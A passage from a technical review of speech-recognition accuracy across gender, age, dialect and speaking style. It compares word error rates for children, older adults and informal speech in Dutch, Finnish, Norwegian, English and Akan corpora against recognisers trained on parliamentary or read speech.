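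Neither recogniser was trained only on parliamentary speech, and their developers have not published the gender mix of the training data. The results therefore show that a recogniser can be about equally accurate, on average, for women and men speaking in a parliament, but they do not show whether balanced training data is the reason.

### Do the explanations fit all the results?

Spontaneous speech alone cannot put women at a disadvantage, since women had fewer errors than men in both studies of telephone calls. Unlike the French recogniser, those that Goldwater and colleagues analysed were trained on casual speech from telephone conversations and had separate acoustic models for women and men. With separate models, a large amount of men's speech could not skew the one for women's voices.

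Perhaps recognisers make more errors on women's speech than on men's when they are trained mainly on men and then used on a different style of speaking. That would fit the French, Finnish and telephone results, but the studies also differ in language, recording quality and much else, so other explanations would fit too. Researchers could test the idea by training recognisers on prepared speech with different shares of women and testing them all on conversation.

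Professional delivery may explain part of the pattern. Women and men who spoke frequently on French programmes had the same median WER, and members of parliament are practised speakers too. But professional delivery doesn't explain why women had lower error rates than men in the Finnish parliament, or among ordinary people on the telephone.

Delivery could still have contributed to the French gap, because occasional speakers vary in how practised they are. They include both a minister who gives one short interview and a passer-by who answers one question. If these programmes mostly invited men as experts and women as members of the public, the men would have sounded more practised on average, and the recogniser could have made fewer errors on their speech for that reason alone. Garnerin and colleagues had no data on occupation or experience to check this.

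Standard pronunciation could explain more of the results than the other explanations can, including women's lower error rates in the Finnish parliament, in the 2005 broadcasts and on the telephone, and their lower median error rate on prepared French speech. But only the 2005 study measured pronunciation, and standard pronunciation doesn't explain why error rates were so much higher for women in the spontaneous French programmes.

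### Comparing like with like

In all these studies, researchers tested recognisers on whatever recordings they had, so the women and men also spoke on different programmes and subjects, into different microphones, and with different amounts of preparation. Any of these differences can cause a gap in error rates.

Age comparisons have the same problem. On Fair-Speech, the corpus of smart-speaker commands, error rates were higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for any other age group. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* attributes this to poorly balanced groups, because there is no obvious reason why voices in early middle age should be harder to recognise.

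Which age group has the highest error rate also depends on the recogniser. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that, on the same Fair-Speech recordings, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rates of any age group with Whisper models (11.8% with the medium-sized one) but the lowest with Qwen3 models (2.8% with one of them). The Finnish results for age come from a single recogniser, so another might rank the same members differently.

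*AHELM* (2025), a set of tests for models that process both audio and text, compares errors on the same sentences read by women and men, which removes differences in wording. Most of the models showed no significant difference, and the two that did, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni, made fewer errors on women's speech. On LibriSpeech, where the readers read different books, several models made fewer errors on men's speech.

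Researchers can compare women and men of similar age who hold the same role, speak on the same programme and have prepared to the same degree. The French recordings already have the role and style labels needed for part of this comparison. Researchers cannot have members of parliament repeat a debate word for word, and the result would be read speech if they did.

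## Tests on children and older adults

Parliaments have no children and few members over 70, so researchers test recognisers on these groups with corpora recorded for the purpose. Among native speakers reading aloud, primary-school children usually have the highest error rates. Recent recognisers transcribe older adults nearly as accurately as teenagers when they read aloud, but much less accurately when they speak freely.

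### How children's speech differs

Children's shorter vocal tracts raise their formants. As a rough model, the vocal tract is a tube closed at one end, with its lowest resonance at

F = c / 4L,

where c is the speed of sound and L is the length of the tube. If c is 350 metres per second, a man's tract of 17.5 cm resonates at 500 Hz and a child's of 12.5 cm at 700 Hz. The higher resonances rise by the same 40%. A recogniser that has learned only where adults' vowels lie may therefore mistake a child's vowel for a different one.

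Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition* that children also speak more slowly, vary their pace more and articulate less precisely. Fuckner, Horsman and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Bias in ASR Systems*, found error rates of around 35% on Dutch children's words containing the consonant "sh". The recognisers sometimes printed "ziek" (ill) when a child said "chic".

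Children's grammar and vocabulary add to the problem. If a six-year-old says "we goed there", a language model trained on adult text will give "goed" a very low probability, which makes the recogniser more likely to output "good" or "went".

### Dutch recognisers trained on adults

The most detailed comparisons of age groups use JASMIN, a corpus of recordings of people from the Netherlands and Flanders reading aloud and answering a machine's questions. It has no native speakers aged 17 to 64, so teenagers serve as the comparison group.

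Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on 483 hours of Dutch from 2,863 people aged 18 to 65. The recordings included informal speech from telephone calls, as well as news and reading, but no children or older people. The 2023 study used much the same data with newer network designs. Fuckner and colleagues then tested two ready-made recognisers, a large version of Whisper and a Dutch version of wav2vec 2.0, a network that Meta pre-trained on untranscribed speech.

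Each cell in the table gives the word error rate (WER) for reading, then for talking to the machine. The 2023 column gives results for the more accurate of that study's two recognisers.

| Group | 2021 recogniser | 2023 recogniser | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native children, 7–11 | 35.3%; 43.4% | 25.8%; 30.0% | 17.4%; 24.1% | 13.9%; 16.9% |
| Native teenagers, 12–16 | 18.4%; 35.3% | 14.0%; 22.8% | 10.9%; 17.8% | 8.0%; 13.3% |
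| Native adults, 65 and over | 24.2%; 39.5% | 18.6%; 30.6% | 10.9%; 25.2% | 8.7%; 19.6% |
| Non-native children, 7–16 | 55.1%; 61.6% | 42.0%; 42.5% | 28.0%; 38.8% | 18.8%; 25.0% |
| Non-native adults, 18–60 | 56.9%; 61.3% | 43.6%; 43.7% | 28.1%; 39.3% | 18.8%; 32.1% |

Fuckner and colleagues conclude that the newer recognisers are less biased, and the gap in WER between children and teenagers reading aloud did fall, from 11.8 percentage points with the 2023 recogniser to 5.9 with Whisper. But the ratio of children's WER to teenagers' fell only from 1.8 to 1.7. The wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper figures include Flemish native speakers and the others do not, so small differences between columns mean little.

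A foreign accent raised error rates more than being a child did. Error rates were no higher for non-native children than for non-native adults, though some of the children were as old as 16.

Whisper's WER was higher for talking than for reading, by 10.9 points for older adults and 5.3 for teenagers, but by only 3.0 for children. Feng and colleagues noticed in a few recordings that children often read haltingly. Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Transcribing Children's Speech* that Dutch children misread something in 53.5% of JASMIN's read utterances. A reading test for seven-year-olds therefore partly measures how well they read, and probably overstates how many errors a recogniser would make on their ordinary speech.

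Gender differences were mostly small and usually favoured women and girls, although men supplied more of the training speech in the 2023 study (230 hours, compared with 193 from women). The largest differences were among non-native adults. When they talked to the machine, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 35.8% for women and 44.7% for men. Among native speakers, older adults had the largest gaps. Whisper's WER for reading was 6.9% for older women and 11.7% for older men. Boys did better than girls when talking to the machine, with a WER of 15.5% compared with 18.2%. The 2023 recogniser shown in the table also did better for boys on this task, by three percentage points, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

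### Older adults

Much of the disadvantage for older people reading aloud in the Netherlands seems to come from dialect. Whisper's WER for this group was 12.0% in the south but 5.9% to 8.2% in the other three Dutch regions, about the same as for teenagers. With the 2021 recogniser, regional differences were much smaller among children and teenagers, which suggests that older speakers have stronger accents.

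Dialect does not explain why Whisper made more errors with older adults than with teenagers when they talked to a machine. Its WER for older adults was at least 16.7% in every Dutch region, while for teenagers it never exceeded 14.7%. Feng and colleagues listened to some of the older readers whose recordings had the most recognition errors and found that they articulated less clearly, possibly because they were over 75. Unclear articulation may matter more in free speech, but nobody tested that.

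Tests on Flemish speakers show how much the ranking of age groups depends on the training data. Herygers, Verkhodanova and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Flemish automatic speech recognition*, tested a recogniser trained only on speech from the Netherlands. It made the fewest errors on older Flemish adults, and its WER for read speech was about 65% higher for children than for that group. Feng and colleagues found the same order, with WERs of 22.5% for older Flemish readers, 30.1% for teenagers and 35.3% for children.

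Herygers and colleagues suggest that Belgian and Netherlandic Dutch have been diverging, and that older Flemish people therefore sound more like the training speakers than younger ones do. With Whisper, Flemish teenagers again had the lowest word error rate for reading (8.6%, compared with 9.7% for older adults).

Conversation among very old people can be much harder to recognise. *SeniorTalk* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents recordings of 202 Mandarin speakers aged 75 to 85 talking in pairs about subjects such as health and retirement. The largest Whisper model tested had a character error rate (CER) of 57.7%, while Paraformer, a recogniser trained on 60,000 hours of Chinese, had 14.9%, so old voices alone can't explain Whisper's result. The corpus has no younger speakers for comparison, so it cannot separate the effects of age, dialect and conversation.

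### A recogniser trained on audiobooks and parliament

In *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026) tested twelve recognisers, including current services from Google and Microsoft, on JASMIN. One of them, Nvidia's NeMo-nl, was trained on 547 hours of audiobooks, 40 hours of sentences read by volunteers and 34 hours of European Parliament speech, which closely matches the kind of training data this report covers.

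NeMo-nl and Meta's MMS, which also learned largely from people reading aloud, made the most errors on JASMIN overall. The researchers' own recognisers, trained on 690 hours of Dutch and Flemish in mixed styles, made fewer errors, even the one that used no pre-trained network. The amounts of transcribed training speech are similar, so speaking style probably explains part of the difference. But JASMIN extends the corpus used to train the researchers' recognisers, which may have given them an advantage, and the network designs also differ.

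All twelve recognisers made more errors on Dutch children than on Dutch teenagers. When people talked to the machine, only NeMo-nl and MMS made significantly more errors on children than on older adults. Seven of the twelve made more errors on older adults in Zhang and colleagues' table of differences, although they write that children fared worst in both speaking styles. Only NeMo-nl made significantly more errors on non-native children than on non-native adults when they talked to the machine. These results fit the idea that training on adults' formal speech is particularly bad for children who speak freely, but a fair test would compare the same network trained on different data.

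### English by school year

Singh, Sahidullah and Kinnunen (2025), in *Causal Analysis of ASR Errors for Children*, break down results for English by age. They tested wav2vec 2.0 and a similar network, HuBERT, both trained entirely on LibriVox audiobooks, and a small version of Whisper. The children, from kindergarten to tenth grade, read aloud for the CSLU Kids corpus.

| School year | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | Whisper |
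|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 66.8% | 71.6% | 84.6% |
| Grade 1 | 42.4% | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| Grade 3 | 30.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| Grade 5 | 22.3% | 20.8% | 18.7% |
| Grade 6 | 64.6% | 53.3% | 30.3% |
| Grade 10 | 55.6% | 45.5% | 22.4% |

Error rates fall steeply with age up to fifth grade. More than half of Whisper's errors on kindergarteners' speech were insertions, words the children had not said. For comparison, the best recognisers have a word error rate below 2% on LibriSpeech recordings of adults reading audiobooks.

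The jump at sixth grade probably comes from different reading material or a change in the scoring, rather than from the children's voices. From that grade up, the number of deleted words is exactly zero for every recogniser.

Singh and colleagues tested spontaneous speech using MyST, a corpus of primary-school pupils talking to a virtual science tutor. WERs were 25.2% for wav2vec 2.0, 23.4% for HuBERT and 21.6% for Whisper. These are close to the rates for third- to fifth-graders reading aloud, so children's spontaneous speech again seems no harder to recognise than their reading, although the two corpora differ in more than speaking style.

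These are older models, but *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of children's sounds and speech, still describes a substantial loss of accuracy when recognisers trained on adult speech are used for children.

Results for children below school age vary widely. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reviews tests on everyday recordings. In one set, made with head-mounted cameras in American homes, the word error rate (WER) was 30% to 37% for adults and 21% to 111% for children, with the highest rates for the youngest. In another set, the WER was 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five. The adult results are a useful comparison because the same recordings have the same background noise.

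### Training on children's recordings

Fine-tuning on a few hours of children's speech can improve accuracy considerably. Fine-tuning on MyST, a corpus of children's speech, cut wav2vec 2.0's word error rate on that corpus from 25.2% to 15.6%, while Whisper's fell only from 21.6% to 19.7%. Wav2vec 2.0 may have improved more because the audiobooks it was trained on were less varied than Whisper's training data.

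It is less clear whether such gains carry over to other recordings. Singh and colleagues report in one table that fine-tuning on MyST also reduced errors on CSLU Kids, but another of their tables shows that it increased errors in nearly every grade. Neither result is usable until someone resolves this contradiction.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Reducing Bias in State-of-the-Art ASR Systems for Child Speech*, Zeisler (2024) fine-tuned a large Whisper model separately on the speech of Icelandic, German, Dutch and Flemish children. Errors fell by about 15% on average. Training on under five hours of Dutch speech cut the Dutch word error rate from about 26% to 17.7%, although the test had only 12 Dutch speakers.

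Lathouwers and colleagues reduced the WER for Dutch children in JASMIN to 5.5% by fine-tuning a medium-sized Whisper model on other recordings from the same corpus. On DART, which contains recordings of third-graders in noisier places, the same model had a WER of 70.4%. Most DART recordings are single words, which give a recogniser no context, and the children were still learning to read. The 5.5% is therefore a poor predictor of the model's accuracy in a classroom.

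Comparisons between studies need similar caution. Lathouwers and colleagues cite earlier word error rates of 9.4% to 43% for Whisper without fine-tuning on children's speech from the JASMIN corpus. The difference between those two figures is larger than most of the improvements reported here.

Fine-tuning cut the largest Whisper model's character error rate on the older Mandarin speakers in SeniorTalk from 57.7% to 23.8%. Paraformer's fell only from 14.9% to 14.4%.

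### Why recordings of children are scarce

Researchers need a parent's consent to record a child, and must keep proof of it, whereas members of parliament already speak in public. Zeisler had to discard some JASMIN speakers because a teacher had lost the consent forms their parents had reportedly signed. To protect the children's privacy, Zeisler kept all the recordings on secure university servers, which makes it harder for others to check or build on the work.

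Data sharing is also restricted. Of the three corpora that ChildVox uses for speech recognition, one is private, MyST has its own licence, and the third has no stated licence. The organisers of the German corpus that Zeisler used withheld the transcripts of its test set.

Children's recordings also take more work than parliamentary ones, which come with an official text. Speech therapists or therapy students attended the JASMIN and German recording sessions. Even when children read from a script, they often misread it, so someone must check what they actually said.

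Lathouwers and colleagues tried to reduce that work by accepting a recording automatically if the recogniser's output exactly matched the script. This selected 42.0% of the utterances in JASMIN and 18.1% of those in DART, and at least 98.3% of those selected were read correctly. But a corpus built this way would contain almost none of the hesitations and misreadings that make children's speech hard to recognise, much as matching against official records removes informal speech from parliamentary corpora.

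Transcribers can also hide children's errors. A researcher on both Feng studies noticed that JASMIN's transcribers seemed to correct children's mistakes more readily than those of non-native adults. If a child says "we goed home" and the transcript has "we went home", a recogniser that outputs "goed" has a WER of 33%, while one that outputs "went" has a WER of 0%. Correction can therefore raise or lower children's measured error rates, depending on the recogniser. The observation is anecdotal, and the transcribers clearly left many mistakes in, since the 53.5% figure for misread utterances comes from comparing their transcripts with the scripts.

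### Missing data or more variable speech?

None of these studies measures how much of children's higher error rate comes from missing training data and how much from the greater variability of their speech. Feng and colleagues list the two as separate causes, and note that groups with very variable speech often do worse even when a recogniser is trained only on their speech.

Leaving a group out of the training data does not by itself cause a high error rate. The adult training data in the Feng studies contained no teenagers either, yet Dutch teenagers had the lowest WER of any group in JASMIN. At 12 to 16, their voices and grammar are apparently close enough to adults' for the recogniser to handle. Younger children differ more from the training speakers, so leaving them out raises the error rate more.

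Improvement after fine-tuning gives a rough idea of how much of the gap more data could close, but it overstates the effect of training on children's voices, because the recogniser also adapts to the microphones, scripts and transcribers' habits. Zeisler's results allow a partial check. The training sets excluded anyone aged 12 or over, yet errors for that group still fell by 8.4%, compared with 13.6% to 19.1% for the younger groups. Perhaps half of the younger children's improvement therefore came from something other than adapting to young voices, although teenagers may also benefit from training on younger children's speech.

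Variability may explain some of what remains, since Herron and colleagues' phoneme classifier did not become more accurate for children even when they trained it only on children's speech.

Short utterances also cause errors. Singh and colleagues estimate that age and the number of words in a recording affect children's error rates most, ahead of background noise and pronunciation. Fine-tuning on children's speech reduced the effects of age and pronunciation, but the effect of the number of words persisted. Zhang and colleagues found that all twelve recognisers had higher error rates on sentences of under five words, for JASMIN's speakers as a whole. A child's two-word answer to a tutor gives the recogniser little context, even if it was trained on many children's speech.

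## The same recogniser on formal and on informal speech

Researchers measure stylistic skew by testing the same recogniser on different kinds of speech, whereas comparisons by gender, age or dialect change the speakers. Finnish recognisers trained on parliamentary debates had word error rates (WERs) of about 7% to 15% on parliamentary speech with a matching language model. On recordings of ordinary people talking about pets, summer or the pandemic, their WERs were 57% to 69%.

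Tests in Norwegian, English and Akan also show large losses in accuracy on informal speech. Speaking style explains only part of these losses, because informal recordings usually also differ from formal ones in vocabulary, microphones and the spelling used in their transcripts.

### Speech donated by the public

The informal Finnish recordings come from a campaign called Lahjoita puhetta (Donate Speech), which Moisio, Porjazovski and colleagues (2023) describe. In 2020 and 2021, the Finnish broadcaster Yle ran comic advertisements on radio and television asking people to record themselves on a website or phone app. The app showed a video, a picture or some text and let people talk for up to ten minutes. One prompt asked them to describe scenes of Finnish summer pastimes to an alien.

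More than 20,000 people gave about 3,600 hours of speech. Half of the recordings last less than about 40 seconds. Professional transcribers wrote out about 1,600 hours word for word, including repetitions, hesitations and half-finished words.

The donors come from every region and age group, although few were under 11 or over 80. Women gave over three times as much speech as men, so the gender imbalance is the reverse of that in parliament. Moisio and colleagues do not know why, but speculate that the advertisements may have run between programmes with mostly female audiences, and note that women may be more likely to answer surveys.

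Donors talk alone, so this is spontaneous speech but not conversation. Nobody interrupts them or speaks at the same time.

### Parliament-trained recognisers on everyday Finnish

Virkkunen and colleagues trained the same type of network on 1,559 hours of parliamentary speech from 2008 to 2016, on 1,783 hours from 2015 to 2020, and on a combined set of 3,087 hours. These recognisers have separate acoustic and language models, so the researchers could change one and keep the other. The table gives WERs for the acoustic model trained on the combined set. The general language model was trained on newspapers, journals and books, and the conversational one on informal Finnish text.

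| Test recordings | Parliamentary language model | General language model | Conversational language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 2008–2016 | 7.1% | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Parliament, 2020 | 10.7% | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| Speecon, mostly read speech | 22.4% | 13.8% | 23.9% |
| Yle news and other broadcasts | 25.5% | 17.0% | 26.8% |
| Donated speech | 65.5% | 62.8% | 57.4% |

With the parliamentary language model, the WER is 58 points higher on the donated speech than on the older parliamentary test. Switching to the conversational language model lowers the WER on donated speech from 65.5% to 57.4%, which removes about eight of those points. The phrasing the recogniser learned from parliamentary text therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the gap.

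Adding more parliamentary speech helps even less. Increasing it from 1,559 to 3,087 hours lowers the WER on donated speech by 1.4 to 3.4 points, depending on the language model.

A change of source does not explain much of the gap either. The Speecon and Yle recordings also differ from the parliamentary ones in speakers, rooms and microphones, but with the general language model their WERs are only 3 to 6 points higher than on the older parliamentary test, compared with 52 points higher for donated speech. Home recordings may have worse sound than broadcast ones, but most of the difference probably comes from the informal speech itself or from how transcribers write it down.

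Training on informal speech makes a much larger difference. Moisio and colleagues trained a similar type of network on the 1,600 transcribed hours of donated speech, about half as much as the combined parliamentary set, and got a WER of 24.0%. They also built the network's language model from the same corpus's transcripts, which gave it a further advantage.

Even without the donors' own recordings, a small amount of colloquial speech seems to bring much of this benefit and to help more than thousands of hours of parliamentary speech. To check the transcribers' work, the researchers used an older recogniser trained on only about 37 hours of colloquial Finnish from three earlier corpora. Its average WER on the donated recordings was around 38%, compared with 57.4% for the recogniser trained on 3,087 hours of parliamentary speech. The comparison is rough, because the 38% covers the whole transcribed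 collection instead of the ten-hour test set, and the older recogniser also had a stronger language model.

End-to-end recognisers did worst. Virkkunen and colleagues trained encoder-decoder networks on the parliamentary recordings and transcripts alone, and got WERs of 10% to 15% on the parliamentary test sets but 80% to 90% on donated speech. Part of that failure probably comes from the length of the recordings. Over 85% of the parliamentary training clips last 15 seconds or less, and networks of this type tend to get stuck repeating the same output on long recordings. The encoder-decoder network that Moisio and colleagues trained on donated speech did this too, and a filter that cut the repetitions lowered its WER on their development set from 45.8% to 28.8%. Virkkunen and colleagues used the same filter, but it cannot recover words the network missed.

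### Sound, spelling and disagreement between transcribers

The error rate stays so high even with a conversational language model that Virkkunen and colleagues suggest colloquial Finnish sounds very different from parliamentary speech. This is plausible, because people hold individual sounds longer when they read aloud than when they talk freely, and in casual speech they shorten words or run them together. An acoustic model trained on slower, fuller pronunciations has few examples of these shorter forms.

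But WER counts a word as an error whether the recogniser misidentified it or only spelled it differently from the transcript. Finnish spelling follows pronunciation closely, and colloquial Finnish has no standard spelling, so transcribers write what they hear. The word for "I" is "minä" in standard Finnish, but a transcriber may write "mä", "mie" or "mää". The parliamentary record replaces many spoken forms with written ones, so a recogniser trained on it may identify "mä" correctly but output "minä", which WER counts as an error.

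Disagreements between transcribers show how much spelling can matter. Before hiring anyone, Moisio and colleagues had four companies transcribe the same hour of donated speech, then scored each transcript against the others as if a recogniser had produced it. The companies differed on 13.6% to 20.5% of words, and the three that were hired differed on 13.6% to 16.0%. One of these three often used the formally correct spelling instead of the spoken form, despite instructions to transcribe exactly.

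The three companies' transcripts differed by only 4.7% to 5.4% in characters, so many of the words they disagreed on differed by just a letter or two. The recogniser trained on 1,600 hours of donated speech had a word error rate (WER) of 24.0%, which sounds poor, but its character error rate (CER) was 7.6%, not far above the disagreement between professionals. Finnish often uses one long word where English needs several, and a single wrong ending makes the whole word count as an error. Finnish WERs therefore look worse than English ones for the same quality of recognition.

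Researchers could measure the effect of spelling by converting colloquial forms to standard ones in both the reference and the output before scoring. Earlier work on Finnish did this, but part of the conversion was manual, and Moisio and colleagues considered it impractical for such a large corpus. Until someone does it for the parliament-trained recognisers, it is unclear how much of their 57.4% error rate comes from misrecognised words rather than spelling differences.

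Most of the 50-point gap is avoidable. *From 2.1M Hours of Raw Broadcast Audio to Finnish Speech SSL* (Getman, Lehtonen and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for recognisers fine-tuned on both parliamentary and donated speech. One of the largest had a WER of 16.3% on donated speech and 6.3% to 7.8% on the two parliamentary tests, a gap of 8.5 to 10 points. The transcribing companies disagreed with each other at a rate of about 16.3%, so spelling differences may account for some of the remaining gap. The recogniser was also far larger than the earlier ones and had been pre-trained on 471,000 hours of mostly broadcast audio.

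### Norwegian speech: reading, debating and talking

Solberg and Ortiz tested one Norwegian recogniser on three styles of speech. They first trained it on 300 hours of people reading aloud, mostly sentences, then fine-tuned it on parliamentary debates. To test it on spontaneous speech, they used the two-minute talks in NB Tale.

| Training speech and language model | Read sentences | Parliament | Spontaneous speech |
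|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentences; newspaper language model | 2.9% | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Then parliament; newspaper language model | not tested | 17.8% | 37.3% |
| Then parliament; language model from both corpora's transcripts | not tested | 15.9% | 39.6% |

The recogniser trained on read sentences was nearly as inaccurate in parliament as on spontaneous talk. Its 2.9% error rate on read speech makes it look more accurate than it is, because the test sentences came from the same corpus as the training data and were all long and grammatical. The rise to 40.6% therefore reflects new microphones, dialects and topics as well as a freer speaking style.

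Training on parliamentary speech narrowed the gap for spontaneous speech, but the WER there was still more than twice that in parliament. Compared with newspaper text, parliamentary text in the language model lowered the WER in parliament by about two points and raised it on spontaneous speech by about two. As in Finnish, a language model suited to formal debate can make recognition of other speech less accurate.

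Most of the dialects that the first recogniser transcribed worst showed the largest improvements. In Trøndelag, the WER fell from 55.8% to 41.4%, and in Sogn og Fjordane from 55.0% to 41.0%. In Oslo, where the first recogniser was most accurate, it fell from 39.0% to 31.3%. The exception was Rogaland-Hordaland, which started at 50.2% and improved by only 8.6 points. The gap between the best and worst dialect areas shrank from 16.8 points to 10.3.

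Solberg and Ortiz call this effect "democratizing". They point out that the people who recorded the read sentences came from many parts of Norway but read text in Bokmål, the more common written standard, which left little room for dialect words and grammar. Members of parliament, by contrast, use their dialects. The read corpus had a reasonable regional mix of speakers, but reading Bokmål text removed much of what makes their regional speech different. Adding more readers from Trøndelag would have done little to restore those differences.

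Parliamentary speech is more formal than casual talk but much freer than reading aloud. This fits Danish evidence that a recogniser trained on the parliamentary recordings in *FT Speech* did about as well on a corpus of read speech as recognisers trained on that corpus, once it had suitable text for its language model. Recognisers seem to transfer much more easily from parliamentary speech to read speech than the other way round.

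### The same people reading and talking

The native speakers who talk freely in the spontaneous part of NB Tale also read newspaper sentences for it, so the two styles can be compared on the same speakers. Solberg, Ortiz and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Norwegian ASR with Limited Linguistic Resources*, fine-tuned a pre-trained network on parliamentary speech, on radio news and current affairs, and on two mixtures of them. The table gives WERs without a separate language model.

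| Training speech | Parliament | Radio | Read sentences, NST corpus | Read sentences, NB Tale | Spontaneous speech, NB Tale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 43.6 hours | 19.5% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| Parliament, 70.3 hours | 9.3% | 24.0% | 11.2% | 25.8% | 25.8% |
| Half of each, 70.4 hours | 9.9% | 17.2% | 9.2% | 23.5% | 24.4% |
| All of both, 114 hours | 7.9% | 15.9% | 8.6% | 21.9% | 23.0% |

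The parliament-trained recogniser had the same WER, 25.8%, on read and spontaneous speech in NB Tale. Its WER on spontaneous speech was 14.6 points higher than on NST, the other read corpus. The measured gap between read and spontaneous speech therefore depends on which sentences people read.

Rare words probably made the read sentences about as hard to recognise as free talk about everyday subjects. The sentences in NB Tale were chosen to cover as many features of Norwegian pronunciation as possible, which brought in many rare words, and many speakers read the same sentences. The word "stokkmaur" (carpenter ant) occurs 240 times in the reference transcripts, but only 56 times in the output of the parliament-trained recogniser. Spontaneous speech would probably have looked harder than reading if the sentences had used ordinary words.

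Parliamentary training gave a lower WER than radio training on spontaneous speech, but a slightly higher one on both read tests. Neither corpus is mainly read aloud, and the researchers do not know why the order changes. The parliamentary set was much larger than the radio set. The half-and-half set had as many hours as the parliamentary set and lower WERs on every test except parliament, so the variety of recordings helped as well as the amount. Its advantage on spontaneous speech was only 1.4 points. Radio interviews and debates are less formal than parliamentary debates, but they are still public speech.

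Solberg and colleagues also checked how much transcription rules affected the scores. Their reference transcripts contain 994 nasal hesitations, written "mmm", which the recognisers almost never output. These hesitations account for little of the error. When they were removed and the spelling of compounds and acronyms was made consistent, the parliament-trained recogniser's WER fell from 25.8% to 24.4% on spontaneous speech and to 25.3% on the matching read sentences.

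The researchers used only Bokmål transcripts. Many of the western Norwegian speakers in the corpora are transcribed in the other written standard, Nynorsk, so the recognisers learned from few western speakers. The parliament-trained recogniser had a WER of 28.6% on spontaneous speech from the west and 21.5% on speech from the east, where many dialects are also closer to Bokmål.

### Audiobook training and English conversation

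Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve (2021), in *ASR4REAL*, tested ready-made English recognisers on read, parliamentary and conversational speech. The table gives the median WER across speakers. The read speech outside LibriSpeech comes from ALLSSTAR, whose speakers are mostly non-native. The parliamentary speech is from non-native speakers in VoxPopuli. Buckeye contains two-person conversations.

| Recogniser | LibriSpeech, easier test | ALLSSTAR, read | European Parliament | Buckeye, conversation |
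|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, trained on audiobooks | 2.2% | 7.9% | 20.4% | 34.5% |
| RASR, trained on 4,500 hours | 3.2% | 6.5% | 15.7% | 27.4% |
| Google's commercial recogniser | 6.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% | 21.9% |

Parliamentary speech again falls between reading and conversation. Accent may make it look harder to recognise here than it is, because the researchers deliberately selected non-native speakers from parliament. Google's recogniser had the highest WER on the LibriSpeech audiobooks and the lowest on the Buckeye conversations, so anyone choosing a recogniser for conversation by its audiobook results would have ranked the best one last.

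Language models helped with formal speech but not much with conversation. The RASR recogniser came with a language model trained on Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. With its recommended settings, the language model raised the WER on Buckeye from 24.9% to 27.4%. Even when the researchers tuned the settings on the test recordings themselves, which gives an unrealistically good result, the WER fell only to 22.6%. The web contains a lot of informal writing, but that writing evidently differs from conversation.

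On CORAAL, a corpus of conversations with African Americans, an audiobook language model raised the word error rate (WER) of one wav2vec 2.0 model from 55.6% to 109%. All the recognisers had trouble with CORAAL, and they made more errors on speakers from the lower of two socio-economic groups. The largest RASR model had a median WER of 43.9% for the lower group and 25.2% for the higher one.

The size of the class gap is uncertain. For several recognisers, the WER at the worst tenth of CORAAL speakers is infinite, which under the usual formula happens only when a reference transcript contains no words. Some of the recordings or transcripts were therefore probably faulty, which could affect one group more than another. The Buckeye results, which don't have this problem, show WERs several times higher than on LibriSpeech.

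### Losses in both directions

Recognisers may do badly on informal speech because it is harder for any recogniser, or because they were not trained on it. Results for Akan, a language spoken by about ten million people in and around Ghana, suggest that unfamiliarity matters a great deal. Mensah, Wiafe and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Akan ASR Models Across Domain-Specific Datasets*, tested seven recognisers on Bible readings, spontaneous descriptions of pictures, crowdsourced sentences and short phrases about finance.

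Two of the recognisers were fine-tuned from the same small version of Whisper. The one trained on Bible readings had a WER of about 37% on the Bible and 80% on the picture descriptions. The one trained on picture descriptions had a WER of about 30% on those and 78% on the Bible. Moving from informal to formal speech therefore raised WER about as much as moving from formal to informal. A third recogniser, trained on finance phrases, had a WER of about 10% on them and over 90% on everything else.

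Style alone cannot explain differences this large. The Bible recogniser was trained on one male narrator, one recording set-up and many biblical names. The finance phrases last less than five seconds each, the picture test has only 120 recordings, and the training sets differed greatly in size. Training on matching speech did not guarantee a low error rate either, since a recogniser trained on the crowdsourced sentences had a WER of 82% on that corpus and 47% on the Bible. The Bible-trained recogniser did best on the crowdsourced sentences, at 64%, perhaps because people read those aloud too.

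Scripture can be the harder test. In Dagbani, another Ghanaian language, *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports a WER of 74.6% on Bible readings and 56.4% on recordings about young people's health. In Ewe, the two rates were close, at 60.8% and 64.0%. Each test had just 50 recordings, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Parliamentary speech can also be difficult to recognise. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), which tests recognisers on English with African accents, reports much lower accuracy on parliamentary recordings and medical conversations than on read speech. A recogniser trained on parliamentary recordings has an advantage on parliamentary speech over one trained on audiobooks.

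### Fine-tuning on formal speech

The Finnish and most of the Norwegian results come from recognisers trained mainly on these corpora. Fine-tuning a general recogniser such as Whisper on formal speech could make it worse at transcribing conversation, even as it improves on tests of formal speech.

*PAREDA* (2026) reports a small effect of this kind on recordings of researchers casually discussing language technology. Without fine-tuning, the medium-sized Whisper had a WER of 13.5%. Fine-tuning on GLOBE, a corpus of non-casual speech in many accents, raised the WER of every size of Whisper by about 1% to 3%. Further fine-tuning on the casual discussions lowered it by at least 10%. Some of that improvement must come from learning the technical vocabulary, because the training and test recordings are about the same subject.

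GLOBE is not a parliamentary corpus, so this is only indirect evidence about EuroSpeech and WorldSpeech. Nobody seems to have published a test of a recogniser on conversation before and after fine-tuning it on either corpus. Such a test would take little work for languages like Finnish and Norwegian, which already have suitable informal recordings.

### What else differs between the recordings

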